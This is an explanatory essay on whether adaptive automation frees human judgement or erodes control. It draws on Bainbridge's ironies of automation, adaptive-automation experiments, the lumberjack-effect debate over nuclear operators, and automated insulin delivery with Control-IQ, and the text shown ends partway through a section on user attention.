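# Keeping humans in the loop when AI systems adapt: does automation make human judgement easier or remove control?

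## What it means to keep a person in the loop when a system adapts

A person is in the loop when an automated system needs their decision or approval to complete an action, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. Adaptive systems complicate both arrangements because their behaviour changes in use. They adjust to conditions, pass tasks to or from a person, or run on a model that someone retrains or updates. An operator's understanding of such a system may therefore be out of date within months.

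A learning thermostat takes over a chore but leaves its owner with much of the control. The owner sets a range, say 16 to 21 degrees, and the thermostat builds a schedule from the times when people turn the heating up or down. After a few weeks nobody touches the dial. The owner can still set the limits (the range of actions or changes the system may make), turn the dial at any moment, and notice from a cold kitchen that something has gone wrong. Defenders of adaptive systems argue that the same arrangement works where more is at stake, as with insulin pumps that set their own doses.

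### Kinds of adaptation and kinds of control

When a thermostat starts the boiler earlier on a frosty morning, its output changes but its rule stays the same. If its sensor fails and it prompts the owner for a setting, a task has shifted from machine to person. If the maker sends new software overnight and the same frost then produces a different start time, the model itself has changed. Engineers call a model locked if the same input gives the same output until the maker releases a new version. A thermostat that keeps learning is not locked, because its response to the same input can change between releases.

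These changes require different things of the owner. In a frost, the owner doesn't have to do anything new. If a sensor fails, someone has to be at home and remember how the dial works. New software may require nothing of the owner on the day it arrives and still make what they have learned about the thermostat out of date.

People can set limits in advance, approve individual actions, or intervene while a system is acting. They can also override a system, which means rejecting or reversing what it proposes or does, either when asked for approval or later. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished human approval of outputs from monitoring with the possibility to intervene, and added that design decisions support both. The thermostat's user sets limits and can intervene, but does not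 approve each action. Coding agents that ask permission before running a command rely on approval.

Retraining can solve problems or cause them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists model drift, in which a system's performance degrades over time, among the risks that overseers have to catch, and retraining among the ways they can respond to it. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which a designer follows results over many cases and eventually retrains the system. The radiologist and the designer are usually different people. A hospital can therefore say truthfully that humans control the system even when the radiologist had no part in its latest change and may not have been told about it.

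### The argument in five premises

The case for bounded adaptation seldom appears in one piece. Put together, it needs five premises:

1. People can set limits so that whatever happens inside them is acceptable.
2. The work that the system takes over is work that people do worse or need not do.
3. The attention this frees goes to judgement.
4. People can notice a failure, and have the time and the means to act on it.
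5. People stay skilled and informed as the system changes.

The thermostat easily meets most of these conditions. Temperature is a single number, harm comes slowly, anyone can feel the cold, and people don't forget how to turn a dial. But a thermostat can stay within its set range and still run up a bill nobody wanted, for example by holding 21 degrees for a fortnight while the family is away. This can happen because the owner set a limit on temperature but not on cost. The gap is easy to notice and fix when there is only one variable, but when a system takes many different actions, someone has to identify every quantity that matters before the system causes harm through one they missed.

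The conclusion combines two claims, that judgement becomes easier and that people keep control. The premises about work and attention support the claim about judgement. Control depends on the limits, on people noticing and acting, and on their staying skilled and informed. Either claim can be true without the other. If the dial is disconnected, the owner still has a warm house and doesn't have to think about the heating, but has no control. If the owner has to approve every firing of the boiler, they have complete control, but judgement is harder because the interesting decisions are buried among hundreds of dull ones. So a finding that a system saves labour is not evidence that anyone controls it, nor is an override button evidence that anyone decides better.

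### Where the argument comes from

The habit of dividing work by comparing people with machines goes back to air traffic control. In *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a report for the US Air Navigation Development Board, Fitts (1951) listed people as better at judgement and improvisation, and machines as better at speed, force and repetition. Read literally, the list implies that engineers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator. The premise about which work to hand over is a modern version of this rule.

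The premise about attention comes from *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), which also reports an informal measurement. In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider, an American psychologist and computing pioneer, tracked what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, and telling an assistant how to plot them. Once he had to compare six experimental results on how well people understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, then a few seconds seeing what he needed to know. He also admitted that, to an embarrassing degree, he chose which problems to attempt by whether the clerical work was feasible.

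The 85 per cent figure comes from one man observing himself, and he hoped he was not typical, so it can't be applied to other people. His proposed mechanism has lasted longer. He argued that clerical work leaves less time for judgement and that a machine can take over that work. In his division of labour, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work between decisions. People also handle very improbable situations when they arise and fill in wherever the program has no routine. He did not explain how someone occupied with goals and hypotheses would stay ready to do this.

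Fitts and Licklider don't settle whether more automation means less human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that a system can have high levels of both. The thermostat fits his claim well, as does a camera that sets its own focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the picture.

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (*The Atlantic*, 2025), MIT economist David Autor and Google executive James Manyika distinguish automation tools from collaboration tools. Automation tools, such as an automatic gearbox, are closed systems that work without oversight. Collaboration tools, such as a stethoscope or a chain saw, multiply expertise that the user must already have. Autor and Manyika argue that AI can serve as either, but not as both at the same time in the same task. Their example of collaboration is the head-up display, which lays flight data over the pilot's view through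 the windscreen. The pilot uses both the display and the controls to land, so there is no abrupt handover if the display locks up. They report that airlines see fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with these displays than with automatic landing systems.

Shneiderman's claim and Autor and Manyika's are compatible if tasks are divided finely enough. A camera, for example, automates focusing but leaves framing to the photographer. Autor and Manyika recommend collaboration where full automation is out of reach and a human expert must remain the fail-safe, a condition that enthusiasts for collaboration tend to omit. They think it would be ridiculous to collaborate with a lift, for instance. They expected AI to stay short of full automation, in a meaningful sense, for most of the following decade. If that forecast is wrong for a particular task, their reason for keeping a person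 involved in it no longer holds.

### What is left for the person to do

The classic objection came from the study of process plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) identified two ironies in designers' attempts to eliminate the human operator, whom they regard as unreliable. The first is that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that designers still leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. Licklider had already noticed systems whose operators mostly did what had "proved infeasible to automate", and he refused to call them symbiotic. Bainbridge treated such systems as a product of the classic approach to automation.

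Automation leaves people to watch the system and take over when needed. Bainbridge compared how experienced and inexperienced operators move a process to a new level. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output moves there smoothly and quickly, while with an inexperienced one it swings back and forth around the target. Skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may have become inexperienced again. This loss of skill after a machine takes over a task is usually called deskilling. It is a particular problem during a manual take-over, because a process that needs one probably has something wrong with it and calls for more skill than usual.

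Operators need to know the current state of a process as much as they need skill. In manual plants, they might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who is called to the controls by an alarm has to act before gaining that awareness. The out-of-the-loop problem is the resulting drop in performance when people must take over from automation they have only been watching.

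Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can signal problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster and weighs more factors than they can. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if the plant bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far to trust their opinion. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's related point that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for.

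Bainbridge remarked that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, so that the trend shows only when it is already beyond control. This is particularly relevant to adaptive systems. For example, if a boiler is failing, a thermostat that adapts might start it ten minutes earlier each week. The kitchen stays warm, and the owner learns of the fault only when no start time is early enough. Without the adaptation, a few cold mornings would have revealed the fault sooner. A limit on temperature would not, because the temperature stays within it until the end.

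Bainbridge wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by taking away the easy parts. The experiments she reviewed had more mixed results. In one, pilots with an autopilot reported planning more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, apparently because they no longer had to fly it by hand. They reported planning less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. Automation can therefore free attention for judgement, but whether people use it that way seems to depend on whether they still think the problem is theirs to solve.

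The evidence on lost skill is contested too. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point to reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' problem-solving skills. They read the aviation evidence as showing that automation leaves manual skill largely intact but degrades situation awareness, the diagnosis of failures and the ability to decide what to do next. This is a problem for the argument that automation frees people to use their judgement, because the abilities that decline are close to the ones it was supposed to free.

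Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study human error and safety, objected more generally to dividing work by list because automating a task changes the work that remains. A Fitts-style division assumes a fixed set of tasks, so that an engineer can automate one without changing the others. In practice, the person takes on new tasks that weren't on the list because they didn't exist before the machine arrived, such as setting it up, working out what it is doing, and deciding whether to trust its output.

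*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers apiece, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the system's characteristic weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The groups were small and the findings are mostly about how the work felt, so they do not show how many errors got through. They do show that automating the grading left people with a different job, overseeing the system, at which these experts were beginners.

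### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that human oversight is effective only when the person overseeing the system meets four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a member of a university admissions committee may need only the freedom to disregard the software's recommendation. A stop button that does not work is what the paper calls a pseudo-option.

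Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would prevent it. A physician who knows a disease well will recognise a wrong diagnosis that a less experienced colleague would accept. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, undermines this condition. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias grows more likely as a system becomes more reliable, since people then have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere.

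Self-control is the capacity to decide on a course of action and carry it through. People can lose it through lack of sleep or because of the job itself. If overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, the overseer lacks the self-control that oversight requires, but not because of a character flaw.

Finally, fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees an admissions system may have all the power and knowledge required, and use them to overturn good decisions. Less dramatic cases are probably more common. For example, an employee who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand because they fear they won't have a good explanation.

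Sterz and colleagues observe that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation therefore cannot make someone responsible for harm, in this sense, by appointing them as overseer without giving them usable controls. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control. People seem to sense when they lack that agency. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one.

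Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", which depends on the setting. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which someone can at least try to measure. Oversight can meet the first set of conditions and still fail this test, since a capable and well-meaning overseer may do worse than the system would have done alone.

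Adaptation makes oversight harder, most clearly by weakening epistemic access, the overseer's understanding of the system. A person can learn in training how a system behaves, including which kinds of case it gets wrong, and oversee it well for a year. Then an update changes which kinds it gets wrong. The stop button still works and the overseer is as alert and willing as before, but is still checking for the old version's errors.

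## Experiments in which control shifts between person and machine

Since the 1980s, psychologists and engineers have studied automation in which the machine works the same way throughout but the division of labour between it and the person changes from minute to minute. This is a simpler kind of adaptation than a software update, which changes a system that someone has already learned to oversee. In adaptive automation, the system decides when a task passes to or from the person, whereas in adaptable automation the person decides.

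*Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018) traces the idea to homeostasis, the body's way of keeping its functions in balance. The machine takes some of the work when operators have too much to do and gives some back when they have too little. According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, too little work can be as disastrous as too much, because operators' attention slips.

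### A simulated job with an automated helper

In a typical experiment, a participant sits at a computer and does several tasks at once. A program can take over one of the tasks, and a rule determines when. In some experiments the program also occasionally fails, so the researchers can see whether the participant notices.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets seen from a drone, replanned a ground vehicle's route when it was blocked, answered radio messages, and watched a map for icons that changed. A target recogniser could take over identifying the targets. One condition had no recogniser and another had it throughout. In the adaptive condition, it came on only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on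 the map.

Participants noticed the most changes with the adaptive recogniser, fewer with the fixed one, and the fewest with no recogniser. Both versions also reduced workload. The adaptive version's advantage over the fixed one was less clear on other measures. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports no significant difference in situation awareness between the two versions.

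Experiments on adaptive automation need a condition in which the help stays constant. If researchers compare adaptive automation only with manual work, they can't tell whether people benefited from the adaptation or just from having some automation. O'Hara and Higgins find this flaw in several of the experiments they review.

### Deciding when to hand over a task

The simplest trigger for shifting control is an event, such as a pilot beginning a weapon delivery, which might activate all the aircraft's defences. In a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, summarised by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, military air traffic controllers used a tool that worked out descent paths for aircraft. Their workload, judged from their pupils and heart rate, was lower when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time. But designers have to anticipate which events matter, and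 event triggers don't adjust to how the person is coping, even though traffic that overwhelms one controller may be comfortable for another.

Measuring performance solves that problem, as in the reconnaissance experiment, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that performance measures can lag by tens of seconds to many minutes. The operator has to perform badly before help arrives, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in combat. The measurement may also require an extra task, adding to the load that the system is supposed to reduce.

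A model of the operator can predict when performance is likely to drop, so the system can act beforehand. The simplest model specifies a time in the mission when people tend to do poorly. It requires no measurement during the task, but it does not account for differences between operators.

Physiological signals respond faster and differ from person to person. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment in which students performed a tracking task while an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded the electrical activity of their brains. One group got automated help when the EEG indicated a rise in workload. Each member of a second group got help on the same schedule as someone in the first group, regardless of their own EEG, and a third group got it at random. The first group tracked better than the other two and reported a lower workload. Since the second group had just as much help, the benefit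 must have come from the timing of the help. A 2007 experiment by Wilson and Russell provides weaker evidence. Signals from the brain, heart and eyes triggered help for people controlling four simulated drones, and their performance improved by 50 per cent, but only compared with having no help at all.

Physiological signals are also noisy. Speaking, moving and strong emotion can affect them, and the same reading may mean different things in different people. A signal that hovers around the threshold can make a task pass back and forth between person and machine every few seconds. O'Hara and Higgins compare this to a "chattering" alarm, which sounds and clears repeatedly as a reading drifts across its limit. The system can wait briefly before switching to make sure the change lasts, but help then arrives later. It can also combine several triggers so that one compensates for the weaknesses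 of another.

Even a well-timed handover is disruptive. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) identifies this disruption as the problem with cycling between manual and automatic control as a long-term strategy. In a Tetris experiment by Di Nocera and colleagues, the automation showed players where the falling block would land. Switching it on or off during play disrupted players' mental rotation of the blocks. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found in 2011 that switching harmed performance when people already had a lot to do, which is when a workload trigger is most likely to cause a switch.

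### Ten minutes of manual monitoring

The experiment most relevant to whether people can notice a failure is reported in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Non-professional participants flew a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and they also had to notice when that system failed. The experiment temporarily gave them more work.

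For the first 40 minutes, people in every group were unlikely to detect the automation's failures. In the middle of the second session, the researchers gave engine monitoring back to some participants for ten minutes, then returned it to the automation. The participants who got the task back were everyone in the "model-based" group and those in the "performance-based" group who had monitored poorly up to then, but no one in the control group.

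Both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures in the last 40 minutes of the experiment. O'Hara and Higgins report an improvement of about 66 per cent, but this is relative to a poor starting point, so people may still have missed many failures. Such a short period also can't show whether the effect would last through a week of uneventful shifts.

It is unclear how much of the benefit came from adaptation. The model-based group also improved, even though its members got the task back at a fixed time. O'Hara and Higgins would not count a fixed schedule as adaptive automation, because nothing about the situation triggers the change. The simplest explanation is that people monitor a task better after doing it themselves. They may have remembered what a healthy engine looks like, or the change may have made them more alert.

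If so, an employer could get much of the benefit by returning tasks to the operator on a timetable, with no sensors or model of the operator. When O'Hara and Higgins visited the American reactor designer NuScale in 2016, it had a similar plan for operators to periodically perform normally automated tasks by hand. But in their 2020 review, O'Hara and Higgins found only one direct test of whether adaptive automation helps people manage failures, the 1996 experiment, and they called the support "quite limited".

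### Which part of the job to automate

A handover rule also has to specify which parts of a job change hands. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that divides a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In a hospital, for example, software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through a pump. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the treatment to a physician.

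Under the model, designers could automate the first two stages to a high level if the software was reliable enough. For decisions involving lethality or safety, they should use a moderate level, with a person taking part in the decision and making the final choice.

An experiment by Rovira and colleagues, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, shows why the choice of action might deserve separate treatment. Participants in a simulated battle had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. Some received a list of possible pairings with facts such as the distance between units. Others received a ranked list, a top three or a single recommendation. When the advice was right, the recommendations improved accuracy more than the plain list did and made decisions faster. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply for everyone who received a ranking or recommendation,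 but not for those with the plain list.

The damage was greater when the software was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people rely more on an aid that is rarely wrong, and that those with the plain list kept working out the value of each option themselves. This counts against the claim that automation frees people for judgement, because the participants with recommendations had less work to do but did not use the spare attention to judge the advice when it was wrong.

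In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a higher level or a later stage of automation as a higher degree. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, they ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. The correlation is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

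| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helps while it works and makes matters worse when it fails. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The evidence is strongest for the benefit in routine work. The effect on workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and in two experiments people reported more work with more automation. Four of the experiments on situation awareness found no effect and two found an improvement.

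The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, where the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because, judging by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. That figure fits with Rovira's findings but doesn't establish a general law about where automation should stop.

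### The dispute over nuclear operators

Most of the participants in those 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. A computer system helped crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. At some point, a valve failed to close.

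The crews did not handle the failure significantly worse with more automation, and their situation awareness improved on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, published in the same issue of the journal, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed, while the automation that assisted the crew kept working. One would expect more help with a plant fault to leave people no worse off, and possibly better off. To test the lumberjack effect, the procedure system itself would have to crash or recommend a wrong step.

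They had four further objections. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failure. It measured situation awareness by asking operators which plant parameters were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted.

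The objection about the valve seems to rule out reading the experiment as a refutation. The result still matters, since a plant's owner cares a great deal about whether crews can handle a stuck valve, and here automation did no detectable harm. But the experiment provides little evidence about what those crews would do if the procedure system misled them.

Jamieson and Skraaning base their doubts on several simulator studies, going back to 1997, which they listed in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*. Replying to another critic, David Kaber, they argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree, so results from simple tasks can't predict how people will perform in a control room. If they are right, adding more student experiments to the meta-analysis would not help predict that performance.

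Other nuclear research gives the lumberjack model some support. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload, but reduced their situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far their model applies to complex work in real settings. For now, there is good evidence that novices lose track of highly automated work in simulated tasks, but the evidence for professionals is mixed.

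### Who should hold the switch

Many operators, especially those proud of their manual skill, may not want a computer to decide when they can use that skill. They may also have trouble predicting what an adaptive system will do. Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that this could be a problem in aviation. An operator who misses a handover may believe the machine is still doing a job it has just given back.

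Adaptable automation avoids this surprise because the operator makes the change, but deciding what to delegate and when adds work. That work tends to come when people are already busy, since that is when they want help. O'Hara and Higgins note that operators sometimes don't bother to switch the automation on for this reason. Overloaded operators may therefore find it hard to judge that they are overloaded.

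Kidwell and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2012, in one of the experiments that O'Hara and Higgins review. Students supervised several simulated autonomous vehicles with a low, medium or high level of automation. They performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level themselves than when their measured performance determined it, but their workload was also higher. The researchers suggested that making the choice kept people in the loop. On this evidence, the benefits of choosing outweighed the extra workload, at least for students in a simulator.

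In a 2013 experiment on moving a robot arm, Li and colleagues tested a system in which either the operator or a drop in performance could change the level of automation, and the operator could override the system's changes. This generally gave better performance and a lower workload than fixed automation or either trigger alone, and participants liked it best. When asked to choose between the two triggers, they preferred their own command because it made them feel more in control and the automatic changes sometimes confused them.

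When a person and a machine can both shift control, there still has to be a rule for which one prevails if they disagree. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan suggested that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them doing what they want. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended that adaptive systems at first leave the decision with the operator, by asking permission or by announcing a change the operator can cancel. They made an exception for some emergency responses, which the system could start without asking.

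These two ways of leaving the decision with the operator carry different risks when the operator is distracted. If the system asks permission and gets no answer, nothing changes, and an overloaded person goes without help. A system that only announces a change will go ahead unless the operator objects, and the operator may not notice. Neither is the safe choice for every task, so designers have to decide whether missing help or an unnoticed change would be worse.

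The nuclear industry has mostly let operators decide when to switch between manual and automatic control. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators choose whether the system for normal operations works manually, gives guidance or performs the control actions itself. But the system returns to manual by itself if it detects an abnormal condition or a major change such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor. Operators therefore don't choose when to take back control in an emergency, which is when Bainbridge expected a manual takeover to demand the most skill.

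## Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they have to take it for life. Too little insulin leaves their glucose high, which damages the body over years and can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can make someone confused and then unconscious.

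Someone who manages their insulin by hand needs a steady background supply, called basal insulin, and single doses, called boluses, for meals and high readings. Suppose one unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers their glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Before a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, with a reading of 190 and a target of 110, they need six units for the food and two for the high reading, minus any insulin still active from the last dose. They have to estimate the carbohydrate, allow for exercise, and repeat the calculation at the next meal. At night, they have to wake up to do it or leave it until morning.

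Automated insulin delivery takes over part of this work. A sensor under the skin reads glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts how the level will change, and a pump worn on the body adjusts the insulin dose. Most commercial systems are hybrids, which adjust background insulin automatically but rely on the user to enter meals.

### One dosing cycle

Control-IQ is an algorithm that runs on pumps made by the American company Tandem. Every five minutes it predicts the user's glucose half an hour ahead. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ Technology User Guide* (2022) lists the thresholds for ordinary waking hours:

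| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| 180 or more | Also gives a correction dose, at most once an hour |
| 160 or more | Raises the background rate, up to a maximum |
| Between 112.5 and 160 | Delivers the programmed background rate |
| 112.5 or less | Lowers the background rate |
| 70 or less | Stops background insulin |

Suppose the person in the example eats a snack at ten o'clock and forgets to dose for it. Their reading is 150 and rising, and the prediction is 170, so the pump raises the background rate. Twenty minutes later the prediction reaches 190. That is 80 above the algorithm's target of 110, so a full correction would be two units. Control-IQ gives 60 per cent of that, or 1.2 units if no earlier dose is still active. No automatic correction can exceed six units, and Control-IQ must wait an hour before giving another because overlapping doses could push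 glucose too low.

By noon glucose is falling. The pump lowers the background insulin rate when predicted glucose reaches 112.5 and stops it at 70. If the algorithm predicts that glucose will drop below 70 within 15 minutes, the pump also sounds an alert, and the person has to eat something because the pump can't remove insulin that is already in the body.

The user is on the loop for these corrections and can cancel one while the pump is delivering it. But the pump doesn't beep or vibrate when a correction starts, so the user would notice it only by looking at the screen.

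### Fast adjustment and slow learning

The changes in this example all follow one fixed rule, but some systems also change the rule's starting point as they gather data. ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators, compares five systems. The MiniMed 780G recalculates its base rate every midnight from the user's total daily insulin. The Omnipod 5 does so whenever the user puts on a new pod (a disposable pump). The iLet starts with only the user's body weight and keeps adapting its doses to their daily glucose patterns.

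Control-IQ learns less. It leaves the programmed background rates alone, but keeps a running estimate of how much insulin the person uses in a day, which helps determine the maximum rate. A second limit depends on a figure for daily insulin that the user enters. If the pump delivers half that amount within two hours, and the condition lasts for 20 minutes, it suspends insulin for at least five minutes and alerts the user. This limit backs up the adaptive maximum, and only a person can change it, but it works poorly if the figure is out of date. Tandem asks people to update the figure when they visit their clinic.

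### Who sets the limits

Tandem fixes Control-IQ's target ranges, the hourly interval and the six-unit cap. The user and their clinician set the background rates, the carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor, which is how much one unit lowers glucose. The user can switch to a sleep mode, with a target of 112.5 to 120 and no automatic corrections, or to an exercise mode, with a target of 140 to 160. The 2025 version, Control-IQ+, still has fixed ranges but accepts daily insulin totals of 5 to 200 units, according to a summary by Innolitics (2025), a medical software consultancy. The range in the 2022 manual was 10 to 100.

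Dosing can differ greatly even when the targets are fixed. NHS Forth Valley's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026) recommends changing the correction factor first when in doubt, because it affects both the background adjustments and the corrections. If the person in the example lowered their correction factor from 40 to 32, the same prediction of 190 would produce an automatic correction of 1.5 units instead of 1.2.

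The systems that ADCES compares differ in how much they let people set, and in what they do when the sensor stops sending readings:

| System | Source of the base rate | Settings that affect automatic doses | After losing the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | User programs it | Background rates, correction factor | Programmed rate |
| twiist | User programs it | Background rates, maximum rate, target range | Programmed rate |
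| MiniMed 780G | Daily insulin, updated at midnight | Target, active insulin time | Rate set by the algorithm, then the programmed rate unless the user enters a blood reading in time |
| Omnipod 5 | Daily insulin, updated with each pod | Target | Rate set by the algorithm |
| iLet | Body weight, then continuous adaptation | Target | Doses based on blood readings the user enters, for up to 72 hours, then no insulin |

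Control-IQ keeps adjusting insulin for the first 20 minutes without glucose readings. It then delivers the programmed rate, up to three units an hour, while an alert repeats every five minutes. Automatic dosing resumes when the readings return. This is safer than stopping insulin, because the body always needs some.

However, the fallback works well only if the programmed rate is right. If the rate is too low, the algorithm may make up the difference every day for months, and neither the user nor the clinic has much reason to correct the rate. When the sensor fails, the user then gets too little insulin. The iLet has no programmed rate that could become outdated, but it also has no manual mode. ADCES calls a backup plan for insulin "vital" in case the sensor is out for longer than 72 hours.

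### What the trials found

Brown and colleagues published the main randomised trial of Control-IQ in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. For six months, 112 people used Control-IQ and 56 used a sensor-augmented pump, which shows sensor readings but leaves most of the dosing to the user. The trial's main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Time in range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with Control-IQ and stayed at 59 per cent in the other group, according to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems*. Tandem Diabetes Care reports a difference between the groups of 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day.

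Most of the gain came from less time with high glucose. Time below 70 mg/dL was already short, at 1.6 per cent with Control-IQ and 2.3 per cent without it. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. One person using Control-IQ developed diabetic ketoacidosis after a failure of the infusion set, which carries insulin from the pump into the body.

The groups differed by about 18 points at night and 10 by day. In a second trial, with 101 children aged 6 to 13, the gap was 26 points at night and 7 by day. Fewer things disturb glucose during sleep, and a sleeping person can't make corrections, so this is good evidence that the system takes over work that people do less well. The pattern may not be general, because *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a 2025 meta-analysis of seven trials, found a similar effect by day and by night, with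 a gain of nearly 12 points overall. It found no significant reduction in low glucose during the day.

Results are also good for type 2 diabetes, in which the body usually still makes some insulin. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials covering 786 adults and found a gain of 22 points. The trials compared automated delivery with conventional treatment, so some of that gain may come from the sensor or the pump rather than the algorithm.

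People also keep the automation on. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, analysed 9,451 users and found that the automation was active for a median of 94 per cent of the time over a year. The study included only people with more than 12 months of data, which leaves out anyone who stopped using the system early.

Insulin dosing suits bounded adaptation unusually well. A sensor can measure glucose, and most people agree on roughly what the level should be. A new reading arrives every five minutes, so the algorithm can correct a small mistake before it grows. If the readings stop, there is usually a simpler way to keep delivering insulin. Few jobs that involve judgement have all of these features. A good result here is therefore weak evidence that the same arrangement would work for hiring or medical diagnosis, where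 it may take months to learn whether a decision was right.

### Whether the user's attention is freed

Time in range measures glucose, not how much attention diabetes takes. A direct test of whether automation frees attention would record people's sleep, their distress about diabetes and the number of decisions they make each day. It would also give the comparison group the same sensor, because a sensor alone saves a good deal of work.

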